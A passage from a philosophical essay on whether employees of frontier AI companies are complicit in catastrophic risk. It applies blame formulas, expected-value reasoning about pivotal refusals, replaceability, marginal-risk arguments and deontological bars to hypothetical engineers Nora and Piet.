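| Piet | 0.9 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 + 0 = 0.09 |

Nora deserves five times as much blame as Piet. They score the same on responsibility and badness. Half of the 0.36 gap between their blame scores comes from her larger contribution, and half from her sharing some of the company's purpose. If she worked only for the money, her blame score would be 0.27, three times Piet's.

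Her contribution score may also be too high. She belongs to a team of forty that would finish the model without her, so if only centrality counted, 0.01 might be more accurate. Her blame would then be 0.189, with 0.18 coming from what she wants and 0.009 from what she does. A review of *On Complicity and Compromise* describes the framework as "a bit clunky" but helpful to people thinking through their predicaments. That seems right. The multiplication is easy, but someone has to choose the numbers, and the hardest to choose are those that separate Nora from Piet.

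### Two flaws in the formula

Badness does not affect the second term. Suppose a man eagerly helps a colleague steal a box of pens, and scores 1 for responsibility, 0.01 for badness, 0.1 for contribution and 1 for shared purpose. His blame comes to 1.001. A chemist reluctantly supplies most of the poison for a massacre, and scores 1 for responsibility, 1 for badness, 0.9 for contribution and 0 for shared purpose. His blame comes to only 0.9. It is absurd to blame the first man more than the chemist, and doing so conflicts with Lepora and Goodin's own principle that the badness of contributing to a wrong derives from the badness of the wrong.

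A similar problem arises with the cook who took her job because she believes in the company's mission. If she scores 0.9 for responsibility, 1 for badness, 0.01 for contribution and 0.8 for shared purpose, her blame is 0.729, well above Nora's. It is strange for a causal view to blame a cook more than an engineer because she is more enthusiastic. The summary doesn't fix a maximum for shared purpose, and a low one would make these results less extreme. A better remedy would be to treat shared purpose as something that makes a contribution worse:

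blame = responsibility × badness × contribution × (1 + shared purpose)

With the same scores, Nora would get 0.324, Piet 0.09, the cook about 0.016 and the man with the pens 0.002. The chemist would still get 0.9.

The other flaw, which is harder to fix, is that a reckless wrongdoer may not have any wrongful purposes, though Lepora and Goodin say that accomplices are worse if they share them. If the relevant purpose is to cause a catastrophe, nobody at the company shares it, and Nora's score under the original formula falls to 0.27. If it is to complete the model, Nora shares it almost entirely. A score of 0.8 for shared purpose would raise her blame to 0.99, and Piet, who also wants the model to work, could no longer score zero.

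Neither reading is satisfactory. Suppose a drunk man wants to drive home, and a friend finds his keys for him. She also wants him to get home, but that aim is innocent and doesn't make her help any worse. Her help would be worse if she shared his indifference to the people on the road. For reckless wrongs, then, the last factor should probably measure how willing the accomplice is to let others run the risk. A worried engineer would score lower than a colleague who thought the risk was worth taking, even if both badly wanted the training run to succeed.

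### A real wrong that may be outweighed

A high score does not settle what Nora or Piet should do. Lepora and Goodin ask first whether an act counts as complicity, then whether the person is responsible for it, then how bad it is, and finally whether it was right on balance. They hold that complicity is a pro tanto wrong, meaning that there is a real moral reason against it, which stronger reasons can outweigh. The aid agencies in Rwanda may have been right to feed the refugees even if doing so also helped the militias.

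Stanbury and colleagues explain that someone who is pro tanto blameworthy has to answer for her part, but may have an answer that clears her of blame. In *Complicity and torture* (2017), a review of Lepora and Goodin's book, Henry Shue accepts that it can sometimes be right to contribute causally to a wrong whose aims one doesn't share.

Mellema disagrees in *Complicity and Moral Accountability* (2016). He also requires a contributing act, but he thinks performing one is always blameworthy. On his view, Piet is not an accomplice if his reasons for staying fully justify what he does. A review of the book objects that this leaves out some of the most interesting cases, such as undercover police officers who assist in crimes to prevent worse ones. Lepora and Goodin describe such people better. An officer who helps to deliver drugs so as to catch the supplier has still helped to deliver drugs,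 and if he had no reason to regret it, he would have no reason to look for another way. The same could be true of Piet, whether or not his research does enough good to justify his job.

Mellema's account of how people contribute is more useful. As Perrine explains in a review of the same book, Mellema separates three grades of involvement:

- A person enables a harm if her act is necessary for the harm to happen in the particular way it did.
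- She facilitates it if her act makes the harm more likely.
- She condones it if her act does neither.

Mellema thinks enabling is more serious than facilitating, and facilitating more serious than condoning. Lepora and Goodin would not count condoning as complicity unless it had at least a chance of contributing causally. Mellema's definition of enabling, however, is easy to meet. If Nora writes a piece of the training code, the finished model depends on her work for its exact form, so if it does harm, she has enabled the harm. But the harm might also have happened slightly differently if the cook had served lunch an hour late. By this test the cook could be an enabler, while someone who made a catastrophe more likely might only be a facilitator. It seems better to rank people by how much they added to the risk.

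### Harm that passes through other people

Bazargan-Forward thinks the principal's free choice to do the harm makes much less difference to an accomplice's involvement than people often feel it does. In one of his examples, I ask a friend to kill my enemy and judge that there is a 60 percent chance he will do it. In another, I build a killing machine that works 60 percent of the time. If the enemy dies, Bazargan-Forward holds me liable on the same basis in both cases, because I culpably caused the death. He concludes that most of what lawyers call complicity is ordinary causal liability. *Moral Responsibility for Another's Free Intentional Action* likewise argues that whether a man brings about a killing with a gun or through another free person makes no difference in itself to his blame for it.

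In *Complicity and Causality*, Gardner (2007) agrees that people can cause one another's free acts, but he still distinguishes accomplices from principals. He argues that someone who hires a hitman causes a death but does not kill, because the hitman is the killer. On his view, killing and torture are wrongs that one cannot commit through another killer or torturer. An accomplice therefore makes a difference to the world by making a difference to what the principal does. Bazargan-Forward replies that this is only a fact about words, since paying someone to lie isn't lying but is morally much the same.

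For AI companies, the dispute depends partly on which wrong the critics allege. Gardner accepts that if it were a wrong simply to act with fatal consequences, anyone who got someone else to commit it would be a principal too. Imposing a risk may be a wrong of this kind. If Nora knowingly does something that raises everyone's chance of dying, she seems to have exposed them to a risk herself, even though her managers decide whether to release the model. Her critics could then accuse her directly and would hardly need the idea of complicity. But they would have to show that her own work raised the risk, which she denies when she says that the others would have finished without her.

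### Contributions that changed nothing

Gardner considers someone who lends tools to a burglar who could have got in without them. He thinks the lender is complicit as long as the tools actually helped the burglar. If the burglar left them in the van, the lender tried to help and failed, which may be wrong but isn't complicity. Kutz and Lawson, by contrast, require no causal contribution. On Gardner's view, an engineer whose code is in the finished model has contributed to it, even if a colleague would have written something just as good, but an engineer whose code the team threw away has not contributed through that code.

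Gardner defends this with the case of an arms dealer who says that if he didn't sell the weapons, somebody else would. Gardner argues that the dealer may not simply offset his own sales against those his competitors would have made, because he answers for his own sales in a way that he doesn't answer for theirs. The dealer could justify his sales by the ones they prevented only if he sold in order to prevent them, and few arms dealers do. So Nora cannot defend herself just by pointing to the thirty-nine colleagues who would have finished the model, unless she took the job to keep them from finishing it without her.

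Gardner anticipates the objection that he has assumed what he needed to prove. He answers that he has assumed only that the helper contributed, not that she was complicit. That is fair, but he still needs to explain what counts as a contribution when the outcome would have been the same without her help.

On one common theory, which Bazargan-Forward describes, an event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first, or if a chain of such links connects them. No single attacker caused D's death on this theory if any two of the three stab wounds would have killed him. On a rival theory, something is a cause if it was a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the result. Each wound was a necessary part of a pair that was enough to kill D, so all three attackers are among the causes of his death. Similarly, if a harm needs *k* contributors and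 *k* + 1 take part, each of them belongs to some group of *k* that would have been enough. This is probably the best answer to the no-difference problem on a causal view, and it applies to Nora if her code was in use when the model was trained.

Bazargan-Forward doubts that this view covers every case. In his example, a villain collects far more than she needs to hire a hitman, and he says that no donation was a necessary part of a sum that was enough. That claim can be disputed for the money she spent, since one can pick out a set of donations that just covers the fee. It is much harder to dispute for a donation she never spent.

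Bazargan-Forward abandons causation to hold even that donor liable. Suppose a disabled man asks a friend to clean his front yard. The friend drives past the house without knowing whose it is, and cleans the yard because she can't bear the sight of it. In doing so, she recklessly damages a neighbour's orchids. The request played no part in what she did, but Bazargan-Forward says the man must still make good the damage because he had authorised her to act for him. Likewise, each donor has accepted the villain's promise to arrange the murder, so the villain acts partly on each donor's behalf. The strength of such a relationship depends on how the two sides see it, how much is at stake and how firm their agreement is. If it is weaker, the person who gave the authority is less liable, and for fewer of the other's acts.

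This explanation fits the donors better than the staff of an AI company. Employees act for their employer, so an ordinary job would make the company answerable for what Nora does, rather than make Nora answerable for what the company does. A company that recruits people by promising to build a powerful AI system is arguably acting partly on their behalf when it builds one, but the promise is vague, and an employee has little of the control over her company that people normally have over someone who acts for them.

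*Being implicated* identifies a different limit. In its example, Adam knowingly pours a toxic solvent into a lake, while a large group of people, misled by a normally reliable source, innocently pour in enough to kill the fish many times over. Adam's share is part of what kills the fish, although they would have died without it. The paper argues that we can properly be indignant at Adam's recklessness, but not at him over the death of the fish, because the others were not at fault. Likewise, an engineer who feared a catastrophe while all her colleagues had good reason to think the work safe could be held accountable for recklessness, but perhaps not for the catastrophe.

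Lepora and Goodin judge an act by what the person could and should have expected when she acted, not by whether it made a difference in the end. On their view, a back-up assassin contributes because the first assassin's gun might jam, even if it doesn't. Bazargan-Forward finds it unclear why a small chance of making a difference should make someone liable for a murder when she in fact made no difference to it. His doubt has less force in the case of an AI company, because the wrong that critics allege is the imposition of a risk. But if centrality counts for much, an accomplice becomes less to blame as more people could do her work. Each extra aircraft the air force sent would slightly reduce each crewman's share of the blame, though it would not clear any of them.

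## The view that only the difference one makes counts

Consequentialists judge acts by how good or bad their consequences are, so most would not begin by asking what share of the blame each crewman deserves. Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, asks how the history of the world would have gone if I had acted differently. If it would have gone better, my act was wrong, whether I caused the bad result or merely allowed it.

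On this view, Nora should compare the risk to everyone if she keeps her job with the risk if she leaves. The danger gives her a reason to leave only if her leaving would reduce the risk, and the larger the reduction, the stronger the reason. Being complicit in what her company does would give her no further reason to leave.

Kagan also rejects the idea that each contributor is responsible for an equal share of the result. Suppose five people together save 25 lives when four of them would have been enough, and the fifth could instead have saved someone else, who died. She should have saved that person, because she added nothing to the rescue. But if each rescuer gets credit for five lives, she was right to join in. Holding each of a company's 5,300 employees responsible for 1/5,300 of a catastrophe would be the same mistake, because it ignores the difference each of them made.

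### Parfit's change of mind

Derek Parfit did not always accept the view that only the difference one makes counts. In *Five mistakes in moral mathematics* (1984), he held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together do harm, even if the harm would have happened without that act. This is close to Kutz's view. According to Petersson, in *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics*, Parfit relied mainly on intuitions about cases in which more people act than the harm requires.

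Parfit (1988) withdrew the claim four years later. In *What We Together Do*, an unfinished draft, he wrote that "the mistake was mine" and that we never need to appeal to the effects of what we do together. In his example, two men shoot him at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither shot made things worse for him, so Parfit explained why each man acted wrongly by appealing to what that man had reason to believe.

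He uses a case about ten miners in a flooding mine to explain why belief matters. The miners are all in one of two shafts, and we have no idea which. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B, and closing the second does the reverse. Closing a third gate saves nine wherever they are. We ought to close the third gate, even though we know that one of the others would save all ten, because each of the others saves only five on average. For a consequentialist, then, the right choice is the one with the best expected result. The expected result is the average of the possible results, weighted by their probabilities.

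If neither gunman knew about the other, each had every reason to think that he was cutting a life short, so each acted wrongly. If they agreed beforehand to shoot, each acted wrongly in agreeing, because this made the other more likely to fire. The case is harder if they made no agreement but each was certain that the other would shoot. Parfit allows that we might still blame them for their motives. He also denies that there is a fixed amount of blame to divide, so two murderers don't each deserve half the blame that one would.

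### One refusal among a thousand researchers

Kagan uses expected results to answer the no-difference problem. In his example, a butcher orders 25 more chickens whenever he has sold 25. A customer who buys one will probably change nothing, but has a 1 in 25 chance of causing 25 more chickens to suffer on a factory farm. On average, each purchase causes one chicken's worth of suffering.

Now suppose that an AI company has 1,000 researchers, including Nora, and will cancel a training run if at least 200 of them refuse to work on it. The run would add 0.5 percentage points to the chance that all 8 billion people die, which comes to 40 million expected deaths. Nora's refusal is pivotal only if exactly 199 of her 999 colleagues refuse. If every number from 0 to 999 is equally likely, the chance of that is 1 in 1,000:

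expected deaths averted = 1/1,000 × 40,000,000 = 40,000

Nora's refusal would almost certainly change nothing, but it would save 40,000 lives on average. Few reasons for taking part in the run could outweigh that.

It makes no difference whether she refuses first or last because, as Kagan points out, only the total matters. If exactly 200 people refuse, each of them is pivotal, including the one who refused on the first morning. If only 199 refuse, any one of the 801 who worked on the run could have stopped it by refusing.

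### What Nora knows about her colleagues

This calculation would not have helped a crewman at Dresden who knew roughly how many other aircraft were flying. Kagan accepts this limit, and imagines being given proof that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken that day. The butcher will then order two more crates whether or not Kagan buys a chicken, so a consequentialist has no objection to his buying one, setting aside any other side effects.

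Nora may know something similar. Suppose each of her colleagues independently has a 5 percent chance of refusing. About 50 will refuse. The chance that exactly 199 do is about 2.5 × 10⁻⁶², so by refusing she averts about 10⁻⁵⁴ expected deaths. Almost anything, including her enjoyment of the work, would outweigh that.

Mark Budolfson makes this kind of objection in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism*. In his example, Richard prints 20,000 paper T-shirts a month and always sells between 14,000 and 16,000. If he sold more than 18,000, he would print 25,000 the next month. By Kagan's reasoning, a customer has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing 5,000 more shirts to be printed, so each purchase should lead to one more shirt on average. But anyone who knows Richard's sales figures knows that he will almost certainly not sell exactly 18,001, so one more purchase will have practically no effect.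 Budolfson argues that real supply chains have slack of this kind, which absorbs the effect of one customer's choice.

The butcher and the AI company also differ in how often they reach a threshold. Mösenbacher, in *Können Konsequenzialisten mit Überdeterminiertheit umgehen?*, distinguishes thresholds that recur from those that occur only once. A butcher who reorders after every 25 sales is never more than 25 sales from his next order. The company has a single threshold of 200 refusals, and if about 50 people will refuse, Nora's refusal would still leave the total about 150 short.

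Budolfson is right that Nora can't assume a 1 in 1,000 chance merely because she lacks a better figure. But the calculation with 5 percent is also unrealistic, because it assumes that she knows the rate exactly and that her colleagues decide independently. People at the same company read the same news and talk to one another, and an alarming accident could change hundreds of minds at once. Suppose Nora is 99 percent sure that the rate is 5 percent, but thinks there is a 1 percent chance of an event that would make all rates from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. Her chance of being pivotal is then about 1 in 100,000, and her refusal averts 400 expected deaths.

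Alastair Norcross, who has defended the same kind of argument as Kagan, replies to such objections that even significantly different calculations could justify the same behaviour. That is easy to believe with 40 million expected deaths, since even a 1 in 40 million chance of being pivotal would avert one expected death. But Nora's duty then depends almost entirely on how likely she thinks a sudden wave of refusals is, and she can only guess at that.

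### Helping without making a difference

Julia Nefsky thinks people can have a reason to act even if they won't be pivotal. In *Featured Philosop-her*, Nefsky (2016) says the ordinary answer to "why bother?" is that doing so could help, and she argues that an act can help without making a difference. A causal contribution counts as help only if it makes progress towards the result rather than being superfluous. Roughly, when the person acts, it must still be possible for the result to fail to come about because too few people do their part.

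If 150 of Nora's colleagues have refused, the campaign may fail for lack of support, so she can help by joining it. If 400 have refused and the company has already cancelled the run, another refusal is unnecessary. This seems to describe why people join campaigns better than the claim that each hopes to be the 200th to refuse.

It is less clear how much Nefsky's proposal adds in a case like Nora's. When it is really uncertain whether enough people will refuse, her chance of being pivotal is usually not small. If each colleague had a 20 percent chance of refusing, her chance of being pivotal would be about 3 percent, and her refusal would avert more than a million expected deaths. When the campaign is hopeless, her refusal makes progress towards something that won't happen, and it is hard to see why she should give up her career for that if she could do more good another way. The proposal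 matters more in cases like the cart of water, where nobody's pint is ever pivotal.

### If I don't, someone else will

A refusal may also fail to make a difference because the company fills the empty post. *Nie ma znaczenia, czy postąpię tak czy inaczej* (Glover 2003), the Polish translation of his 1975 paper, describes a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons. The scientist agrees that it would be better if his country did no such research, but says, correctly, that if he doesn't do the work, someone else will.

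In discussions of careers, this is called replaceability, the extent to which someone else would do a person's work if that person did not. Suppose Nora's work as an engineer would add 1,000 expected deaths over several years, and the slower engineer who would otherwise have the job would add 900. Nora's taking the job then adds 100 expected deaths, not 1,000. If she could have averted 300 by working elsewhere, taking the job results in 400 more expected deaths than working elsewhere would.

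If the other candidate is instead careless and would add 1,200 expected deaths, Nora averts 200 by doing the dangerous work herself. She should still turn it down if her other job would avert 300, but without that option, she should take it. Unlike Gardner, a consequentialist doesn't need to know why Nora took the job to work out whether she should have.

These sums leave out what happens to the replacement's old job. If he comes from a rival AI company, the rival has to replace him too, perhaps from a third company. The chain ends when a company leaves a post empty or hires someone who would otherwise have stayed out of the field. How much dangerous work Nora prevents by refusing depends on which of these happens.

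Replaceability also reduces the good that a person can claim to do. If another alignment researcher would do Piet's work almost as well, Piet can claim only the small improvement he makes over his replacement. He can't count the whole benefit of his research while counting only the extra harm he does.

Glover mainly replies that the weapons scientist has forgotten the side effects of taking the job. If he takes it, he can't do useful research elsewhere, and the other candidates, who may care less about being useful, are less likely to do such research in his place. His colleagues may think better of weapons research because he does it. If he refuses on principle, he may slightly improve the moral climate of science, whereas a rejected candidate would probably just complain about the shortage of jobs. Refusing also lets him campaign against the work without looking like a hypocrite.

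The scientist might plan to take the job and work as slowly as he can without being fired, but Glover doubts that people can confine such dishonesty to one part of their lives.

Some side effects build on themselves, and Glover calls these spirals. A party that loses badly attracts fewer voters next time, so a vote can matter even when it doesn't change the result. Walter's bill would have failed even with his support, but a narrower defeat might have encouraged its supporters to try again.

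Glover admits that side effects sometimes favour taking the job. The scientist may have little influence, a large family to support and almost no chance of other work. Many people would still want him to refuse, on a principle Glover takes from Solzhenitsyn: if the lie must come into the world, let it not come through me. Glover objects that keeping one's own hands clean in this way may harm other people. He argues that we can admire someone who refuses and still think that refusing was the wrong choice.

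### Marginal risk

Companies can make the same argument in terms of a model's "marginal risk", the danger it adds given what other developers are already doing. By this standard, a company may release a model that would be unacceptable if nobody else were building anything like it.

Critics compare this to a laboratory whose careless work on viruses has a 1 percent chance each month of starting a pandemic. If its director learned that another laboratory was equally careless, nobody would think this made his own laboratory's carelessness acceptable. A consequentialist can agree, because his laboratory still adds almost a full percentage point to the risk. If the two risks are independent, the monthly chance of a pandemic is 1.99 percent with both laboratories and 1 percent without his.

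The critics add that there are only about three to ten frontier developers. If the total risk is a serious chance of extinction, even a tenth of it is far too much for one company to add. But dividing the risk this way fails when the danger is very great. Suppose that each developer has an independent 80 percent chance of building a system capable of killing everyone, and a 10 percent chance of making its system safe. Everyone's survival depends on whether the first such system is safe, and each developer is equally likely to be first.

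| Developers | Chance that someone builds the system | Chance of catastrophe | Added by the last developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 72% | 72 points |
| 2 | 96% | 86.4% | 14.4 points |
| 3 | 99.2% | 89.28% | 2.88 points |

Each of the three companies can say that the chance of catastrophe would be only 2.88 percentage points lower without it. These reductions add up to 8.64 points, but if all three companies stopped, the chance would fall by the full 89.28 points. Counting only the difference each company makes therefore leaves out more than 80 points, which is the no-difference problem again. The overlap would be even greater if the systems used similar technology and tended to fail for the same reasons.

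Kagan and Parfit would reply that the differences individuals make don't have to add up to the total. But a rule that counts only marginal risk may leave all three companies building when each would prefer that none did. At these odds, even a selfish company would have good reason to stop if it could be sure the others would too. The critics therefore complain that accepting marginal risk as a standard makes an agreement to stop harder to reach.

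They also object that a company can pass almost any test of marginal risk by taking smaller steps. Suppose the test allows each release to add up to 0.1 percentage points to the chance of extinction. A model that would add 0.2 points fails, but the company can pass by splitting the increase equally across two releases, especially if it judges the second against a background that includes the first. If ten companies each make one 0.1-point release a month, they add 12 points in a year even though every release passes.

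Glover illustrates this mistake with a hundred armed bandits who raid a village and each steal one villager's lunch. A week later they have moral doubts, so each takes one bean from each of a hundred bowls. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit concludes that he has harmed nobody, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover's principle of divisibility says that where harm is a matter of degree, we should count an unnoticeable contribution as a fraction of the harm, not as zero. Shrader-Frechette (1987) argues that probabilistic risk assessment handles such effects better than Parfit's approach does. On either approach, adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance that 8 billion people die means 8 million expected deaths, which no consequentialist would treat as zero.

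A consequentialist should also count how each release affects what rivals do next. If a release encourages rivals to take another step, or makes that step look normal, the company adds more risk than its own model creates. The test is therefore faulty because it leaves out much of the difference a company makes and counts the rest as too small to matter.

One defence of the companies is that people build such systems because they think their taking part improves the odds, not because they think it adds little risk. The critics answer that they object to marginal risk as a standard for the industry, not to any person's reasons for working in it. But to improve the odds, a company has to be much safer than its rivals. In the example with three developers, the third would reduce the danger only if its chance of making a safe system were above about 19 percent, nearly twice the 10 percent chance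 of the other two.

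## The view that such work must be refused whatever good it does

If a company really were that much safer than its rivals, a consequentialist might well tell Nora to work there. Others think it is wrong to join some projects, even to improve them. Their usual example is George, a chemist Bernard Williams invented in *Utilitarianism* (1973), in which J. J. C. Smart defended utilitarianism and Williams attacked it.

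George has just finished his doctorate and can't find a job. His health is poor, his wife has to work, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers to get him a post in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons, which George opposes. The chemist says that if George refuses, the job will go to a rival who has no such scruples and will push the research faster. He admits that the rival's zeal is one reason he wants George to have the job.

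In Williams's other case, Jim is on a botanical expedition when he comes upon a captain whose men are about to shoot twenty villagers. The captain offers to let nineteen go if Jim kills one himself. If Jim refuses, a soldier called Pedro will kill all twenty.

Williams thinks a utilitarian must tell George to take the job and Jim to shoot, and must regard both answers as obvious. That reasoning leaves out the idea that each of us has a special responsibility for what we do ourselves. Utilitarians accept what Williams calls negative responsibility, which means that if I choose not to act, knowing that something worse will then happen, I am responsible for the worse result. Williams objects that this ignores Pedro's own intentions. Jim's refusal doesn't make Pedro shoot, but only leaves him free to carry them out.

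Williams also thinks that utilitarianism undermines George's integrity. Suppose George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. A utilitarian counts that commitment as one satisfaction among many, and expects George to drop it because of what his rival would do. For Williams, George's unease about the work expresses a judgement that it is wrong. A utilitarian could easily include the unease in the total as one man's unhappiness, but if George treats it as just an unpleasant feeling, he has already stopped taking his own judgement seriously.

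Williams concludes that George would be wrong to take the job, but that Jim should probably shoot. So he is not defending a deontological bar, which would hold however many people Jim could save. His argument also gives George's rival no reason to refuse, because the rival has no commitment to betray. Likewise, it gives Nora a reason to refuse only if she opposes the work. Critics of AI companies want an argument that also applies to people who don't object to the work.

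It is also unclear whether Nora is more like George or Jim. Far more lives are at stake than in Jim's case. But Jim's prisoners are begging him to accept the captain's offer, and the people an AI company endangers have not begged Nora to train its next model. Some of them might be glad that Piet works there.

### Clean hands

Glover criticised people who refuse on principle for what he called a possessive attitude towards one's own virtue. Williams replied in a later essay, *Utilitarianism and moral self-indulgence*. He assumes that the choice is real, meaning that something worse will follow if the person refuses, and he is impatient with anyone who tries to escape it. He thinks utilitarians often rely on side effects too speculative to count in any actual case. Some of their opponents insist that hijackers never keep their promises, so giving in to them can't help. Williams suspects both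 sides of looking for a consequentialist argument to support a feeling that has nothing to do with consequences.

For Williams, whether someone is morally self-indulgent depends on his motive. A man may act out of love for Isolde, or because he likes to see himself as a great Tristan. George is not self-indulgent if he refuses because of what the weapons do to people, but he is if he refuses mainly to admire his own principles. Utilitarians can have the same fault, as does the man Williams describes who abandons someone who depends on him, for the general good, because he likes to think of himself as a virtuous utilitarian. By this standard, Piet would be self-indulgent if he stayed at his company mostly for the pleasure of being the man who made AI safe. The accusation may be true of some people who refuse and some who join, so we can't use it to decide which of them is right.

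### Lesser evils

Hill (1983), in *Moral purity and the lesser evil*, considers choices we face only because others are prepared to do wrong. His example is President Truman, who apparently saw the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki as an evil but thought far more people would die if Japan's leaders continued the war.

Hill used "purism" for the view that one may never do evil, even to prevent a greater one, and "pragmatism" for the view that one may and should do the lesser evil. In *Two views on political lesser evil*, Garcia Gibson (2018) defends pragmatism in politics. He points out that purism would forbid a small lie that saved someone from a murderer, and he knows of no author who holds it. A deontological bar is narrower than purism and belongs to what he calls absolutism, which forbids only certain kinds of evil.

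In a case Alan Gewirth used to defend absolutism, terrorists threaten to destroy a city with a nuclear bomb unless a lawyer named Abrams tortures his mother to death. Gewirth says that Abrams must refuse, and that he isn't responsible for the deaths that follow, because the terrorists' own choice comes between his refusal and the explosion. Garcia Gibson doubts that other people's choices can remove responsibility in this way. Suppose Aurora is deliberately driving at Frank, who can't see or hear her coming, and a bystander could easily push him clear. The bystander ought to do so, even though Aurora would be the killer. Gewirth's defenders could reply that pushing Frank is not itself wrong, and that another person's choice excuses someone only when preventing the harm would require doing wrong. Garcia Gibson doubts that they could justify this restriction.

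A different argument for refusing fits AI better. People who do a lesser evil know that they are doing it, but can only estimate the chance that it will prevent the greater one. They tend to overestimate that chance, especially when they stand to gain, so allowing for the odds may not be enough. Garcia Gibson replies that bias also affects our judgement of what is evil. A politician who steals, for example, may persuade herself that punishing thieves is wrong. That is true, but it doesn't help Nora, because her salary gives her a motive to underrate the wrong she is doing as well as to overrate the good, and both biases favour taking the job.

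Hill himself takes a middle position. As Garcia Gibson reports it, we should do the lesser evil only if it prevents a substantially greater one. Hill gives four reasons:

- We want to treat other people with respect and care.
- We want our acts to express our values.
- We need to know in advance what our duties are, which we could not if we were always on call to prevent evil.
- Love and friendship depend on nearly unconditional commitments. Nobody wants a friend who promises never to hurt them unless it would prevent something worse elsewhere.

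Garcia Gibson answers that we also owe respect to the victims of the greater evil, and that standing by may betray our values just as badly. He accepts the points about duties and friendship for private people but not for politicians, who volunteer to be on call when they take office. Walter therefore couldn't use those points to excuse himself, and arguably neither could an AI company's chief executive, who makes decisions that affect everyone.

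Hill's condition matters if Nora would add 1,000 expected deaths and the careless candidate for her job would add 1,200. A consequentialist might tell her to take the job, but Hill would presumably tell her to refuse, because 1,200 is not substantially more than 1,000. If the other candidate would add 100,000, Hill might let her accept, but someone who thinks such work must be refused whatever good it does still would not.

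### The guard who is only 90 percent as brutal

Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Deontological Bars?*, asks how we could identify deontological bars, the moral rules that forbid an act whatever good it does. He is writing about a dispute among people who worry about AI, some of whom want to help the least irresponsible companies win the race while others want to pause or ban the research. Each group is a little nervous that the other is violating one of these rules.

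People who help the companies understandably attract suspicion. If one company's product has a 90 percent chance of ending in catastrophe and another's has an 80 percent chance, supporting the second looks rather like endorsing evil. Alexander mentions an online poll about a similar choice, whether to become a concentration camp guard if you expected to get away with being only 90 percent as brutal as the average guard. Many people feel that they must not take the job, even though the prisoners would be better off.

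People who work with AI companies worry about mass campaigning. To win elections, opponents of AI would need slogans, short videos and allies who care about other things. They would have limited control over who joined them, and some who joined might be violent.

Alexander looks for a rule that gives the right answer in cases he is sure about, beginning with assassination. Even if killing a bad elected leader would do good, he thinks it is wrong, partly because far more people believe that they can foresee such results than really can. If everyone acted on such a belief, no leader would be safe. He tries three tests:

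| Test | Where it works | Where it fails or becomes unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Act as if everyone would follow your rule | It forbids assassination | It tells Ukraine to abolish its army, since a world without armies would have no wars |
| Do not be the first to break a norm that generally works | It lets Ukraine keep its army and still forbids assassination | It lets a blogger mislead readers for a good cause, since many others already do |
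| Do nothing that would be bad if everyone did it, unless the norm has broken down so that others would exploit your restraint | It lets Ukraine keep its army and forbids the blogger to mislead readers | It doesn't fix how much a person must stand to lose before the exception applies |

Alexander concludes that neither group is currently breaking a bar. He thinks the norm against supporting AI companies has thoroughly broken down, since the companies have tens of thousands of employees and hundreds of billions of dollars in investment. He also thinks nobody else is holding back from supporting the least responsible companies in the expectation that people like him will hold back too. He sees the norm against mass politics as clearly not working either, and suggests that campaigners might only have to behave no worse than average, or no worse than their opponents.

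He admits that the same reasoning would let someone take the guard's job. He thinks that to rule this out, you would have to commit to acting as if everyone would follow your rule, even though you know they won't. But then you would have to explain why Ukraine may keep its army.

However, his verdict on the companies seems to rest on the second test. He had already found that test inadequate, since he doesn't think he is entitled to mislead his readers just because many bloggers do. By his third test, others breaking a norm excuses you from following it only if they would exploit your restraint. This might distinguish the AI company from the guard. A careful company that stopped might lose the race to a careless one, much as Ukraine would lose a war. A man who turns down the guard's job makes the prisoners slightly worse off, but the other guards gain no advantage over him, because he isn't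 competing with them.

If so, the third test could permit the company's work and still forbid the guard's, but it would not obviously permit Nora's. Alexander says that losing 10 percent of his subscribers to less honest bloggers would not justify misleading the rest. Nora's team would finish the next model without her, so her restraint would barely harm her company and would give rivals almost nothing to exploit. Her usual defence, that she makes no difference, therefore counts against her here.

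### Choosing for everyone who thinks alike

There is an argument for acting as if others would follow your rule, at least when many of them reason as you do. Imagine identical twins in separate rooms, each of whom can press a button to gain $10 and cost the other $100. Whatever one twin does, the other gains by pressing. But if they think exactly alike, they will both press or both refrain, so each should refrain. Their choices match because the same reasoning produces them, not because either twin causes the other's choice.

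Nora's refusal was practically useless when each of her 999 colleagues had an independent 5 percent chance of refusing and the company would cancel the training run only if 200 people refused. Now suppose that 250 of those colleagues reason just as she does and so will reach the same conclusion. If she decides to refuse, at least 251 people will refuse and the company will cancel the run, averting 40 million expected deaths. If only 100 colleagues reason as she does, then Nora, those colleagues and the few others who refuse will total about 146, and the run will go ahead.

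In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith considers the same argument as applied to companies while explaining why he took a job helping to design the character of Anthropic's AI, Claude. If the race is like the twins' dilemma, perhaps Anthropic should adopt the policy it wants every company to adopt, and stop. Carlsmith answers that some of the competitors say, in effect, that they will keep going whatever anyone else does. Their choices don't depend on reasoning like his, so he can't treat his choice as also deciding theirs. Some decision theories might require him to follow the policy these people would choose if they had better views, but he finds that less natural.

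His answer is good but incomplete, because it matters how many competitors will race regardless. In the earlier example, one of three equally dangerous developers could lower the chance of catastrophe by only 2.88 percentage points by stopping. Suppose one of them will race regardless, while the other two reason alike. If those two stop, the chance falls from 89.28 to 72 percent, a drop of 17.28 points. They could defend continuing only if each had about a 36 percent chance of making its system safe, compared with the rival's 10 percent. A developer considering only its own choice would need about 19 percent.

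It is hard for an individual researcher to know who reasons as she does. Two engineers may read the same arguments and still decide differently because one has a mortgage. The argument also applies to people who join. If Piet takes a job because he believes he is one of the few who can improve the company from inside, he in effect chooses for everyone who believes the same about themselves, including those who are mistaken. Carlsmith doesn't try to settle the whole calculation, but he has a fairly strong intuition that at least some of the safety researchers he knows at AI companies are right to be there, even after allowing for bars and correlated choices.

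### Rules for a working researcher

In *Principles for the AGI Race*, Saunders proposes rules that would limit the damage if the person following them were wrong. He worked on OpenAI's alignment teams for three years and sometimes imagined himself as a physicist on the Manhattan Project. He hoped he would have resigned, as Joseph Rotblat did, once it was clear that Hitler would not get an atomic bomb.

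By his definition, people are racing if they do something that would otherwise be bad for the world because they think it is better that they win than that someone else does. He gives eight principles:

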